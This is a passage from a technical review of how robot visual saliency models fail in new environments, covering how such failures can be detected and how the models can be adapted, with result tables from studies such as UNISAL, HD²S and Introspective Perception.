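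Recent work on other tasks combines the resemblance test with the model's own confidence. *Query2Uncertainty* (Beemelmanns, Nekrasov and colleagues, 2026) studied detectors that locate objects in three dimensions around a vehicle. Standard calibration methods failed when conditions changed. A method that also accounted for how common an object's features were in the data did better than the standard methods in both familiar and changed conditions, with cameras and with laser scanners. For networks that assign a class to every pixel, *Energy-Aware NECO for Single-Pass Pixel-wise Out-of-Distribution Detection in Semantic Segmentation* (2026) finds that a score based on the geometry of the features isn't enough by itself. Both results support combining the signals, but neither study tested saliency maps.

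### A second network that predicts failures

A robot can also learn from experience which images its vision system is likely to misread. In *Introspective Perception*, Daftry, Zeng and colleagues (2016) trained a network to predict when a drone's vision system would fail. The drone flew through a forest with one forward camera, estimated distances from its images and chose a path from a set of 78. For training, the team added a pair of stereo cameras and treated their distances as correct. They measured accuracy on each image as the share of paths that the single-camera system correctly classified as clear or blocked.

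The failure predictor receives the current image and the recent motion in the video, but not the vision system's output. The team collected 60,000 images at several locations, in summer and winter. They kept whole sequences together when they held out 10,000 images for testing, which keeps nearly identical frames from appearing in both the training and test data.

The team compared methods by sorting the test images by predicted reliability and measuring how the error fell as the system skipped those rated least reliable. The failure predictor did better than the vision system's own confidence, and it also worked with two other methods of estimating distance. For the least accurate of these, its own confidence was hardly better than chance. In flight, the drone performed a short evasive maneuver whenever the predicted probability of failure exceeded 0.5. It then covered more than 1,000 metres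 on average before the pilot had to step in, clearly further than without the predictor.

A failure predictor takes little computation because it can reject an image before the main system processes it. But it also learns from a particular setting, so it may know that glare and fast turns cause errors in the forest, while a house may cause kinds of errors that never occurred there. The drone's predictor did flag open ground, which it hadn't seen before. This is encouraging, but the flight tests had no correct distances to compare against, so the team couldn't check whether the vision system failed at that point.

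Later systems locate errors more precisely. *IVOA* (2019) criticises earlier predictors for giving only one prediction per image. *Competence-Aware Path Planning via Introspective Perception* (2021) predicts the probability of an error for each image region, then uses these predicted errors to estimate the probability that the robot will fail to navigate. This intermediate step is necessary because serious failures are too rare to learn from directly.

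*Introspective Perception for Mobile Robots* handles the change of setting by collecting errors where the robot works. For a saliency model, this would require correct labels in the new house, some of which the ENSTA depth program could supply. The predictor would then be most useful where the depth program can't help, such as for objects more than four metres away or while the program is off. Nobody in these studies trained such a predictor for a saliency map.

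### Checking the map against another sensor

Depth is a good check on a saliency map because depth errors and saliency errors have different causes. Warm light and dark wood can cause errors in a model that uses colour, but they hardly change the shape of a chest in the depth data. Craye and colleagues compare the saliency map with depth labels to choose where the robot should learn next, but they didn't test whether the comparison can detect that the map has become unreliable in a new building.

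The check doesn't have to run on every frame. The depth program takes 0.7 to 2 seconds per image, so one check every ten seconds would use 7% to 20% of the processor's time.

The robot's usual error, 1 − F1, would make a bad alarm because it also rises when objects become rarer. In an empty corridor, a single wrongly marked pixel gives an F1 of 0 and so the maximum error of 1. A better alarm would separately track the share of depth-labelled object pixels that the map misses and the share of floor and wall pixels that it marks.

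Neither rate covers pixels without a depth label, so the robot should also record how much of each image it could check. If depth labels cover only a third of a kitchen full of glass and steel, a low error there means little. If the two programs disagree, the depth program may be at fault, since it sometimes gets the floor wrong. The check would also miss a change in the robot's job.

A robot with two ordinary cameras can use a cheaper method, which is to look for differences between the objects detected in the left and right images. *IVOA* mentions earlier work that did this. The method can expose errors caused by glare in one lens, but if the same saliency model processes both images, it will probably miss the toy chest in both. The depth check doesn't work for fixation maps, because distance doesn't show where people would look. Checking those maps requires people and an eye tracker.

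### How many alarms are real?

Even an accurate detector can produce mostly false alarms if failures are rare. Suppose 2% of frames have a bad saliency map, and a detector catches 90% of them but also flags 5% of the good frames. Out of 10,000 frames, the detector catches 180 of the 200 bad ones and flags 490 of the 9,800 good ones. Only 180 of the 670 alarms, or about 27%, are real. At five frames per second, the robot would get an alarm every three seconds on average.

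Reducing the false alarm rate to 1% would raise the share of alarms that are real to 65%. Waiting for two alarms in a row probably wouldn't achieve this, because successive frames are nearly identical, so a rug that causes one false alarm is likely to cause another in the next frame.

The same detector becomes much more informative if the robot moves to a house where 40% of the maps are bad:

| Out of 10,000 frames | Home building | New house |
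|---|---|---|
| Bad maps | 200 | 4,000 |
| Real alarms | 180 | 3,600 |
| False alarms | 490 | 300 |
| Share of alarms that are real | 27% | 92% |
| Share of frames with an alarm | 7% | 39% |

The share of flagged frames rises from 7% to 39% when the robot moves to a new setting, so the robot can ignore most single alarms and still notice the move. An average over several minutes and several rooms is a much better sign of a new setting than any one frame.

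The calculation assumes that the detector works as well in the house as it did at home, which is doubtful for a detector that responds to unfamiliar images. If harmless rugs and curtains raised its false alarm rate to 30%, it would flag 31% of the frames even if only 2% of the maps were bad. To find out whether the flags mostly reflect bad maps or false alarms, someone could check a random sample of maps by hand. If 60 frames from different parts of the house contain no bad map, the true share of bad maps is probably below 5%, since a share of 5% or more would produce a sample with no bad maps less than one time in twenty.

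## What reduces the loss: broader training, adaptation, or relearning on site?

If a saliency model fails in a new house, the choice of remedy depends on what is available there. Training on more environments in advance requires no data from the house. Aligning features or copying other models' maps requires images from the house but no labels. Correcting a few of the model's parameters requires some labelled images, and relearning requires a robot that keeps working in the house and has a source of labels.

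### One network for several datasets

Droste, Jiao and Noble (2020), in *Unified Image and Video Saliency Modeling*, trained a small network called UNISAL on SALICON's photographs and three video datasets at once. People watched the 1,000 varied videos of DHF1K without a task. Viewers of Hollywood-2, which consists of film clips, and of UCF Sports had to identify the action. The datasets share most of the network, but each has its own version of four parts:

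1. Normalisation layers rescale each feature by its average and spread in that dataset.
2. Sixteen smooth blobs represent where viewers of that dataset tend to look.
3. A weighted sum turns the last 64 feature maps into one map, so a feature can count for more in one dataset than in another.
4. A final blur matches the sharpness of that dataset's fixation maps.

The normalisation layers deal with covariate shift, and the blobs deal with prior shift. The weighted sum can handle some concept shift, for example if people who have to name the action look less at bystanders. The network also uses a recurrent part to carry information from one video frame to the next, but skips it for photographs.

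The team also trained UNISAL on each dataset separately. These are the correlations between the predicted and recorded maps:

| Trained on | Tested on DHF1K | Tested on Hollywood-2 | Tested on UCF Sports |
|---|---|---|---|
| DHF1K | 0.481 | 0.612 | 0.553 |
| Hollywood-2 | 0.422 | 0.672 | 0.566 |
| UCF Sports | 0.375 | 0.475 | 0.614 |
| SALICON | 0.410 | 0.565 | 0.561 |
| All four | 0.490 | 0.673 | 0.644 |

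Training the network on one other dataset, instead of the one it was tested on, lowered its score by 8% to 29%. It did worst on other datasets when trained on UCF Sports, which has only 103 training videos. Training on SALICON worked surprisingly well given that it consists of photographs and mouse movements, and the loss on UCF Sports was only 9%. But a different network trained on SALICON lost more than half its score on driving videos, so how useful a dataset is for training can depend on the new setting.

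Training on all four datasets was at least as good as training on the right one alone, and helped most on the smallest. Bellitto, Proietto Salanitri and colleagues (2020), in *Hierarchical Domain-Adapted Feature Learning for Video Saliency Prediction*, separated the effect of the extra data from that of the dataset-specific parts. These are the NSS scores of their video network, HD²S:

| Tested on | Trained on that dataset | Trained on all three | All three, with dataset-specific parts |
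|---|---|---|---|
| DHF1K | 2.806 | 2.811 | 2.875 |
| UCF Sports | 2.803 | 2.922 | 3.114 |
| Hollywood-2 | 3.235 | 3.349 | 3.352 |

Nearly all of the gain came from the dataset-specific parts on DHF1K and from the extra data on Hollywood-2. On UCF Sports, both contributed.

These gains apply to datasets that were part of the training. Bellitto and colleagues point out that UNISAL needs a label for each image's source dataset to select the right parts of the model. A robot in an unfamiliar house would have to use parts trained for another setting, which might not suit the house.

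Kümmerer and colleagues tested UNISAL on their five photograph collections without retraining it. The UNISAL team had already fine-tuned the model on one of them, MIT1003. On the other four, it reached between 19% and 69% of the information gain of the fully trained DeepGaze MSDB. UNISAL is also an older and smaller network, which explains some of the shortfall.

DeepGaze MSDB, a unified model from 2025, did better on three of the four collections when run with averaged settings and no training on the collection being tested. But on DAEMONS it scored 0.538 bits, and UNISAL scored 0.712. UNISAL may have had the same advantage as DeepGaze IIE, since the team also ran it at its best image size for each collection. Still, five years of better networks and more data did not guarantee a better score on an unfamiliar collection.

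### How much do better features help?

DeepGaze MSDB takes its features from CLIP and DINOv2, large networks trained on far more images than any saliency dataset contains. If such features were enough, a model could learn how to map them to saliency once and use that mapping in every environment.

The best evidence for this is that the model scored 1.499 bits on the greyscale crops of the Kienzle dataset, almost three times UNISAL's 0.510. The newer model had also trained on more eye-movement datasets, so we can't attribute the whole difference to its features.

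The same features weren't enough on SALICON's mouse-tracking data, where the model needed new settings to beat center bias. Features describe only what is in an image, so a model can't learn from them how viewers' attention was recorded.

Models with good features still make some errors on photographs. Kümmerer and colleagues show one image in which their model misses a broken circle in a simple pattern, and another in which people look at a spot where something is hidden from view. The first error resembles the trouble older networks had with odd items, although one image is weak evidence that the problem persists.

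The ENSTA model's test in a house suggests that features should matter more for a robot that looks for objects. That model used GoogLeNet. A model with today's features might need no local training if the robot's job stays the same, but this would have to be tested in several buildings.

### Making two settings look alike

Feature alignment uses unlabelled images from the new setting to train a network whose features don't reveal which setting an image came from. The hope is that a rule learned from such features in the office will also work in the house. HD²S does this with a technique called gradient reversal:

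1. The network receives a batch of labelled videos from the old setting and a batch of unlabelled videos from the new one.
2. It predicts saliency for the labelled batch and computes the saliency error, L_sal.
3. A small classifier looks at the features of both batches and guesses which setting each video came from. Its error is L_dom.
4. The classifier's weights change so that it guesses better.
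5. The feature network's weights change so that saliency improves and the classifier guesses worse.

For a weight θ in the feature network and a step size η, the update is

θ ← θ − η (∂L_sal/∂θ − λ ∂L_dom/∂θ).

The minus sign in front of λ reverses the gradient. Bellitto and colleagues raise λ from 0 to 1 during training so that the network can first learn something about saliency. λ reaches 0.46 after a tenth of the training and 0.99 halfway through. HD²S predicts four maps, from shallow to deep features, before combining them, and each map has its own classifier.

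The table compares the NSS without alignment, with alignment, and after fine-tuning on labels from the new dataset:

| Trained on → tested on | No adaptation | Alignment | Fine-tuning with labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| DHF1K → UCF Sports | 2.483 | 2.514 | 3.001 |
| DHF1K → Hollywood-2 | 3.063 | 3.101 | 3.426 |
| UCF Sports → DHF1K | 2.237 | 2.160 | 2.688 |
| UCF Sports → Hollywood-2 | 2.469 | 2.386 | 3.298 |
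| Hollywood-2 → DHF1K | 2.467 | 2.461 | 2.753 |
| Hollywood-2 → UCF Sports | 2.476 | 2.389 | 2.780 |

Alignment helped only in the two cases where the network had learned from DHF1K, closing just 6% and 10% of the gap to fine-tuning. It lowered the score in the other four cases. It also reduced the NSS on DHF1K's own test videos from 2.781 to 2.709.

The team suggests that alignment failed because UCF Sports is too small and Hollywood-2 too uniform to learn general features from. This fits the results better than the team's other explanation, that alignment failed partly because viewers of those two datasets had a task and viewers of DHF1K didn't. The difference in task can't be the main reason, because the two successful cases also combine a dataset with a task and one without, while two of the failures involve only datasets with a task.

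In another test, the team aligned DHF1K with a fourth dataset, LEDOV, and tested on the other two. AUC rose from 0.889 to 0.900 on UCF Sports and from 0.922 to 0.926 on Hollywood-2. Aligning with the test dataset itself had raised AUC by only 0.003 on UCF Sports and not at all on Hollywood-2. Alignment may therefore have helped more by reducing overfitting in general than by preparing the model for a particular setting. Some of these differences could be noise, because the unaligned scores vary by up to 0.003 between the two tests.

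Alignment can fail even if the classifier guesses at random. In the bound by Ben-David and colleagues, alignment shrinks the distance between the settings but can increase λ, the error of the best shared model (a different λ from the one above). If many office images contain chairs and few house images do, features that detect chairs help the classifier tell the settings apart. Alignment then pushes the network to weaken those features, even though a robot looking for chairs needs them.

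### Copying the maps of other models

Another approach is to use existing saliency models to label the new images. Zhu, Qi and colleagues (2023) did this in *Unsupervised Self-Driving Attention Prediction via Uncertainty Mining and Knowledge Embedding*, where they trained a network to predict drivers' attention using driving videos but no recorded gaze from drivers.

ML-Net and UNISAL, two models trained on SALICON, first predict a saliency map for every frame. These predictions serve as "pseudo-labels". An object detector then finds pedestrians, bicycles, motorcycles, traffic lights and stop signs, and the program multiplies each map by M + 0.3, where M is 1 on these objects and 0 elsewhere. If the models rated a pixel on a pedestrian and a pixel on a shop front equally, the pedestrian pixel's value is now 4.3 times as high. But a pedestrian whom both models missed still has a value near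 zero, because the multiplication raises it by only 30%.

Finally, a new network learns to match both maps. The loss is

L = Σ [KLₙ exp(−eₙ) + ½ eₙ],

where KLₙ is the mismatch with the nth model's map and eₙ is an estimate of how uncertain that map is. For a given mismatch, the loss is smallest when exp(−eₙ), the weight of that map, equals 1/(2 KLₙ). A map that the network matches half as well should get half the weight. This reduces the influence of a model that disagrees with the rest, but if both models make the same mistake, the network can match them easily and gives the mistake full weight.

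On BDD-A, the finished network reached a correlation of 0.635. The same network reached 0.657 when trained on BDD-A's real gaze data, but only 0.287 when trained directly on SALICON. Using unlabelled driving videos and two existing models therefore recovered 94% of the difference between those two scores.

Most of this improvement came from copying ML-Net's maps, which alone gave 0.608. Combining two models and weighting them by uncertainty raised this to 0.626, and marking the traffic objects added another 0.009. ML-Net had also learned from SALICON, so much of the improvement may have come from ML-Net transferring to driving better than the comparison network did. Checking this would require testing ML-Net's own maps on BDD-A without any driving labels.

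The method also worked without frames from the new setting. On DADA-2000, the network did about as well with pseudo-labels for BDD-A's frames (0.488) as with pseudo-labels for DADA-2000's own frames (0.483), so it apparently learned something about driving in general. The version trained on BDD-A pseudo-labels also beat the one trained on BDD-A's real gaze data, which scored 0.447 on DADA-2000, though the real-gaze version was slightly ahead on DR(eye)VE. Real labels can carry biases specific to their dataset, and pseudo-labels may carry fewer of them.

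Adding a third or fourth teacher model lowered the correlation on BDD-A to about 0.62. In one example, the network missed a truck crossing from the right behind parked vehicles. Zhu and colleagues tested the method on recorded videos, not in a moving car.

### How a model can train itself into error

A robot could also use its own maps as pseudo-labels, which would need neither people nor other models. But its errors could then become part of the training data.

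In a new house, a model might score chairs at 0.6 and toy chests at 0.4. If it labels every pixel above 0.5 as salient, the chairs become positive examples and the chests negative ones. Suppose each round of training moves the scores halfway towards these labels:

| Round | Chairs | Chests |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.60 | 0.40 |
| 1 | 0.80 | 0.20 |
| 2 | 0.90 | 0.10 |
| 3 | 0.95 | 0.05 |

The model grows more confident about both, and its error against its own labels falls in every round, which looks like steady progress on the training curve. But the chests are now much harder to recover, because a small improvement in the lighting that might have lifted a score from 0.40 to 0.55 won't lift it from 0.05 to 0.5. If the robot trained on the raw scores instead, nothing would change, since the model already matches them perfectly.

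A third option is to train only on pixels with very high or low scores. This avoids borderline cases but not confident mistakes, which are common in unfamiliar settings. Labels from an outside source, such as a depth camera, keep the model from training on its own mistakes, because the source's errors don't follow from the model's.

In one experiment by Zhu and colleagues, the order of training made a large difference. When they trained first on a quarter of BDD-A's real labels and then on pseudo-labels for the remaining frames, the correlation fell to 0.422. In the reverse order it was 0.629. They attribute the drop to the small labelled set, which they say taught the network too strong a center bias, but both versions used a set of that size. It seems more likely that pseudo-labels did the most harm when they came last, though even the better order didn't outperform pseudo-labels alone.

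### Adapting while the robot works

Test-time adaptation adjusts a model while it is in use, based on the unlabelled images it receives. Kümmerer and colleagues name two kinds that have succeeded in other areas of machine learning, but they don't test either.

The simpler kind of adaptation recomputes the averages and spreads in the normalisation layers. Suppose a feature averages 10 with a spread of 2 in the office, where chair pixels have a value of 14. The normalised value of a chair is then (14 − 10)/2 = 2. In a dimmer house, all the values drop by 4, so chairs have a value of 10, which normalises to 0 under the old statistics. If the robot measures the new average of 6, which it can do without labels, the normalised value of a chair returns to 2.

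This may help saliency models, because the averages in their normalisation layers differ between settings and can be measured from images alone. In UNISAL, the averages in a normalisation layer were strongly correlated among the three video datasets (at least 0.82) but hardly at all between those datasets and SALICON (below 0.03).

The method could fail in an empty corridor if the feature varies little there. If the average is 6 and the spread is 0.5, for example, a patch of wall with a value of 7 has a normalised value of 2, the same as a chair. The robot should therefore collect its statistics over several rooms and update them slowly.

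The other kind, a method called Tent, also adjusts the model to make its predictions more confident (lower in entropy). On an object map, this can have the same effect as training on the model's own labels. On a fixation map, it concentrates the probability on fewer places, although viewers in the new setting may spread their gaze more widely. A few recordings from real viewers would show which way to adjust the map, which is why about 50 labelled images can do more for a fixation model than any number of unlabelled ones.

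### Relearning on site, and forgetting

A robot that learns continuously, as the ENSTA robot does with RL-IAC, can pick up new features of the house as well as new settings. The risk is catastrophic forgetting, in which a model loses what it learned about the old setting while learning the new one. *Visual Memorability for Robotic Interestingness via Unsupervised Online Learning* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2020) explains why this happens in neural networks. Gradient descent changes all the trainable weights to fit the new data, including weights still needed for the old setting. Retraining on old and new data together would avoid this but takes too long for a robot about to start work.

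The ENSTA forest doesn't use gradient descent, but it would forget too, because new samples replace old ones in its store. If the robot moved from the office to a house, 99% of the office samples would be gone after about 920 frames, or 10 to 31 minutes at the depth program's speed.

This does no harm if the robot never returns to the office. If it works in both places, the simplest remedy is to reserve part of the store permanently for office samples. Storing 50,000 of them would take about 205 megabytes at four bytes per feature value. But the forest would then have to fit both places with one rule, which is impossible if chairs count as salient in only one of them.

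Wang and colleagues take a different route with a robot that learns which scenes are "interesting". Their system gives a score to each camera frame, not to each pixel, and it learns in three stages:

1. Before the mission, an autoencoder (a network that compresses images and reconstructs them) learns general features from a large collection of images. Its weights then stay fixed.
2. Within minutes, the robot stores features from a few hundred images of scenes that its operators consider uninteresting.
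3. During the mission, it compares each frame with its memory, scores the frame as interesting if nothing there resembles it, and then adds the frame to the memory.

A truck is therefore interesting when it first appears and less so after it has been in view for a while. The comparison also allows for sideways and vertical shifts, so a moving camera doesn't make a familiar wall look new.

The memory consists of blocks of features. When a frame with features x arrives, block Mᵢ changes by

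Mᵢ ← (1 − wᵢ) Mᵢ + wᵢ x.

The weights wᵢ add up to one, and each is proportional to exp[γ tan(πDᵢ/2)], where Dᵢ is the similarity between the frame and block i, and γ is the writing rate. The tangent protects old memories by concentrating each change in the most similar block. With two blocks at similarities of 0.9 and 0.5 and γ = 1, the closer block receives 99.5% of the change. Without the tangent, it would receive 60%, and the other block would lose 40% of its content in a single frame.

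Even at the remaining 0.5% per frame, a block would keep less than 1% of its old content after 1,000 frames. Tripling γ makes the leak negligible in this example, so whether the robot remembers an old building depends heavily on the γ its builder chooses.

*Unsupervised Online Learning for Robotic Interestingness with Visual Memory* (Wang, Qiu and colleagues, 2021) describes a later version that directs more of its writing to little-used memory blocks. This version processes 69 frames per second, up from 14. On recordings robots made in tunnels, it was on average 20% more accurate than the best earlier unsupervised methods. The team also ran it on ground vehicles during exploration.

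This is good evidence that a robot can adapt quickly without labels, but the system solves a different problem. It stops marking things as interesting once it has seen them often, whereas a robot that collects mugs must give the hundredth mug the same priority as the first. The team recommends an ordinary trained detector when the target is known, such as a person detector for search and rescue.

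Saliency models may also avoid forgetting by changing very little. In UNISAL, the weights that combine features into a map had correlations above 0.81 between datasets, so most of what makes a feature salient carried over. If a model keeps its shared network fixed and learns only a few settings for each place, the robot can store the office settings and reload them when it returns. This works only if the shared network suits both places.

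### Specialist or generalist?

The ENSTA team's case for specialising is strongest for a robot that stays in one building and gets its labels automatically, especially if the local rule contradicts the general one. A specialised model also doesn't have to be worse on the kind of data it was trained on. On CAT2000, COCO-Freeview and DAEMONS, the models that Kümmerer and colleagues trained on that dataset alone slightly outperformed the one trained on all five datasets.

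However, each of those models had at least 900 labelled images, and a general model is the better starting point when there is little local data. HD²S scored an NSS of 2.803 when trained on UCF Sports from scratch, but 3.001 when trained on DHF1K first and then fine-tuned on UCF Sports. Starting from Hollywood-2, which is less varied, gave only 2.780, so the breadth of the first dataset matters. A general model also works from the first day and has no building-specific training to forget.

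These arguments conflict less than they seem to. A builder can start with a general model, correct its settings with a few labels, and let it relearn more only if the corrections aren't enough. The evidence for each step comes from different tasks and measures, so the gains in this table can't be ranked against one another:

| Remedy | Needed from the new setting | Measured gain | Tested on a robot? |
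|---|---|---|---|
| Training on four photograph collections instead of one (Kümmerer and colleagues) | Nothing | Closed 42% of the inter-dataset gap | No |
| Feature alignment (Bellitto and colleagues) | Unlabelled videos | NSS changed by between −0.09 and +0.04 | No |
| Copying other models' maps (Zhu and colleagues) | Unlabelled driving videos | Correlation of 0.635, compared with 0.287 after training on SALICON and 0.657 with real labels | No, recorded driving videos |
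| Adjusting fewer than 20 settings (Kümmerer and colleagues) | About 50 labelled images for most of the gain | Closed 76% of the generalization gap with all the training images | No |
| Fine-tuning the whole network (Bellitto and colleagues) | A full labelled dataset | NSS rose by between 0.29 and 0.83 | No |
| Relearning with depth labels (Craye and colleagues) | Continued operation with a depth camera | Best of the compared methods at home; no comparison with a model brought from another building | Robot's recordings, simulated driving |
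| Visual memory for interesting scenes (Wang and colleagues) | Continued operation, optionally a few hundred uninteresting images | About 20% more accurate than earlier unsupervised methods | Yes, ground vehicles; accuracy measured on recordings |
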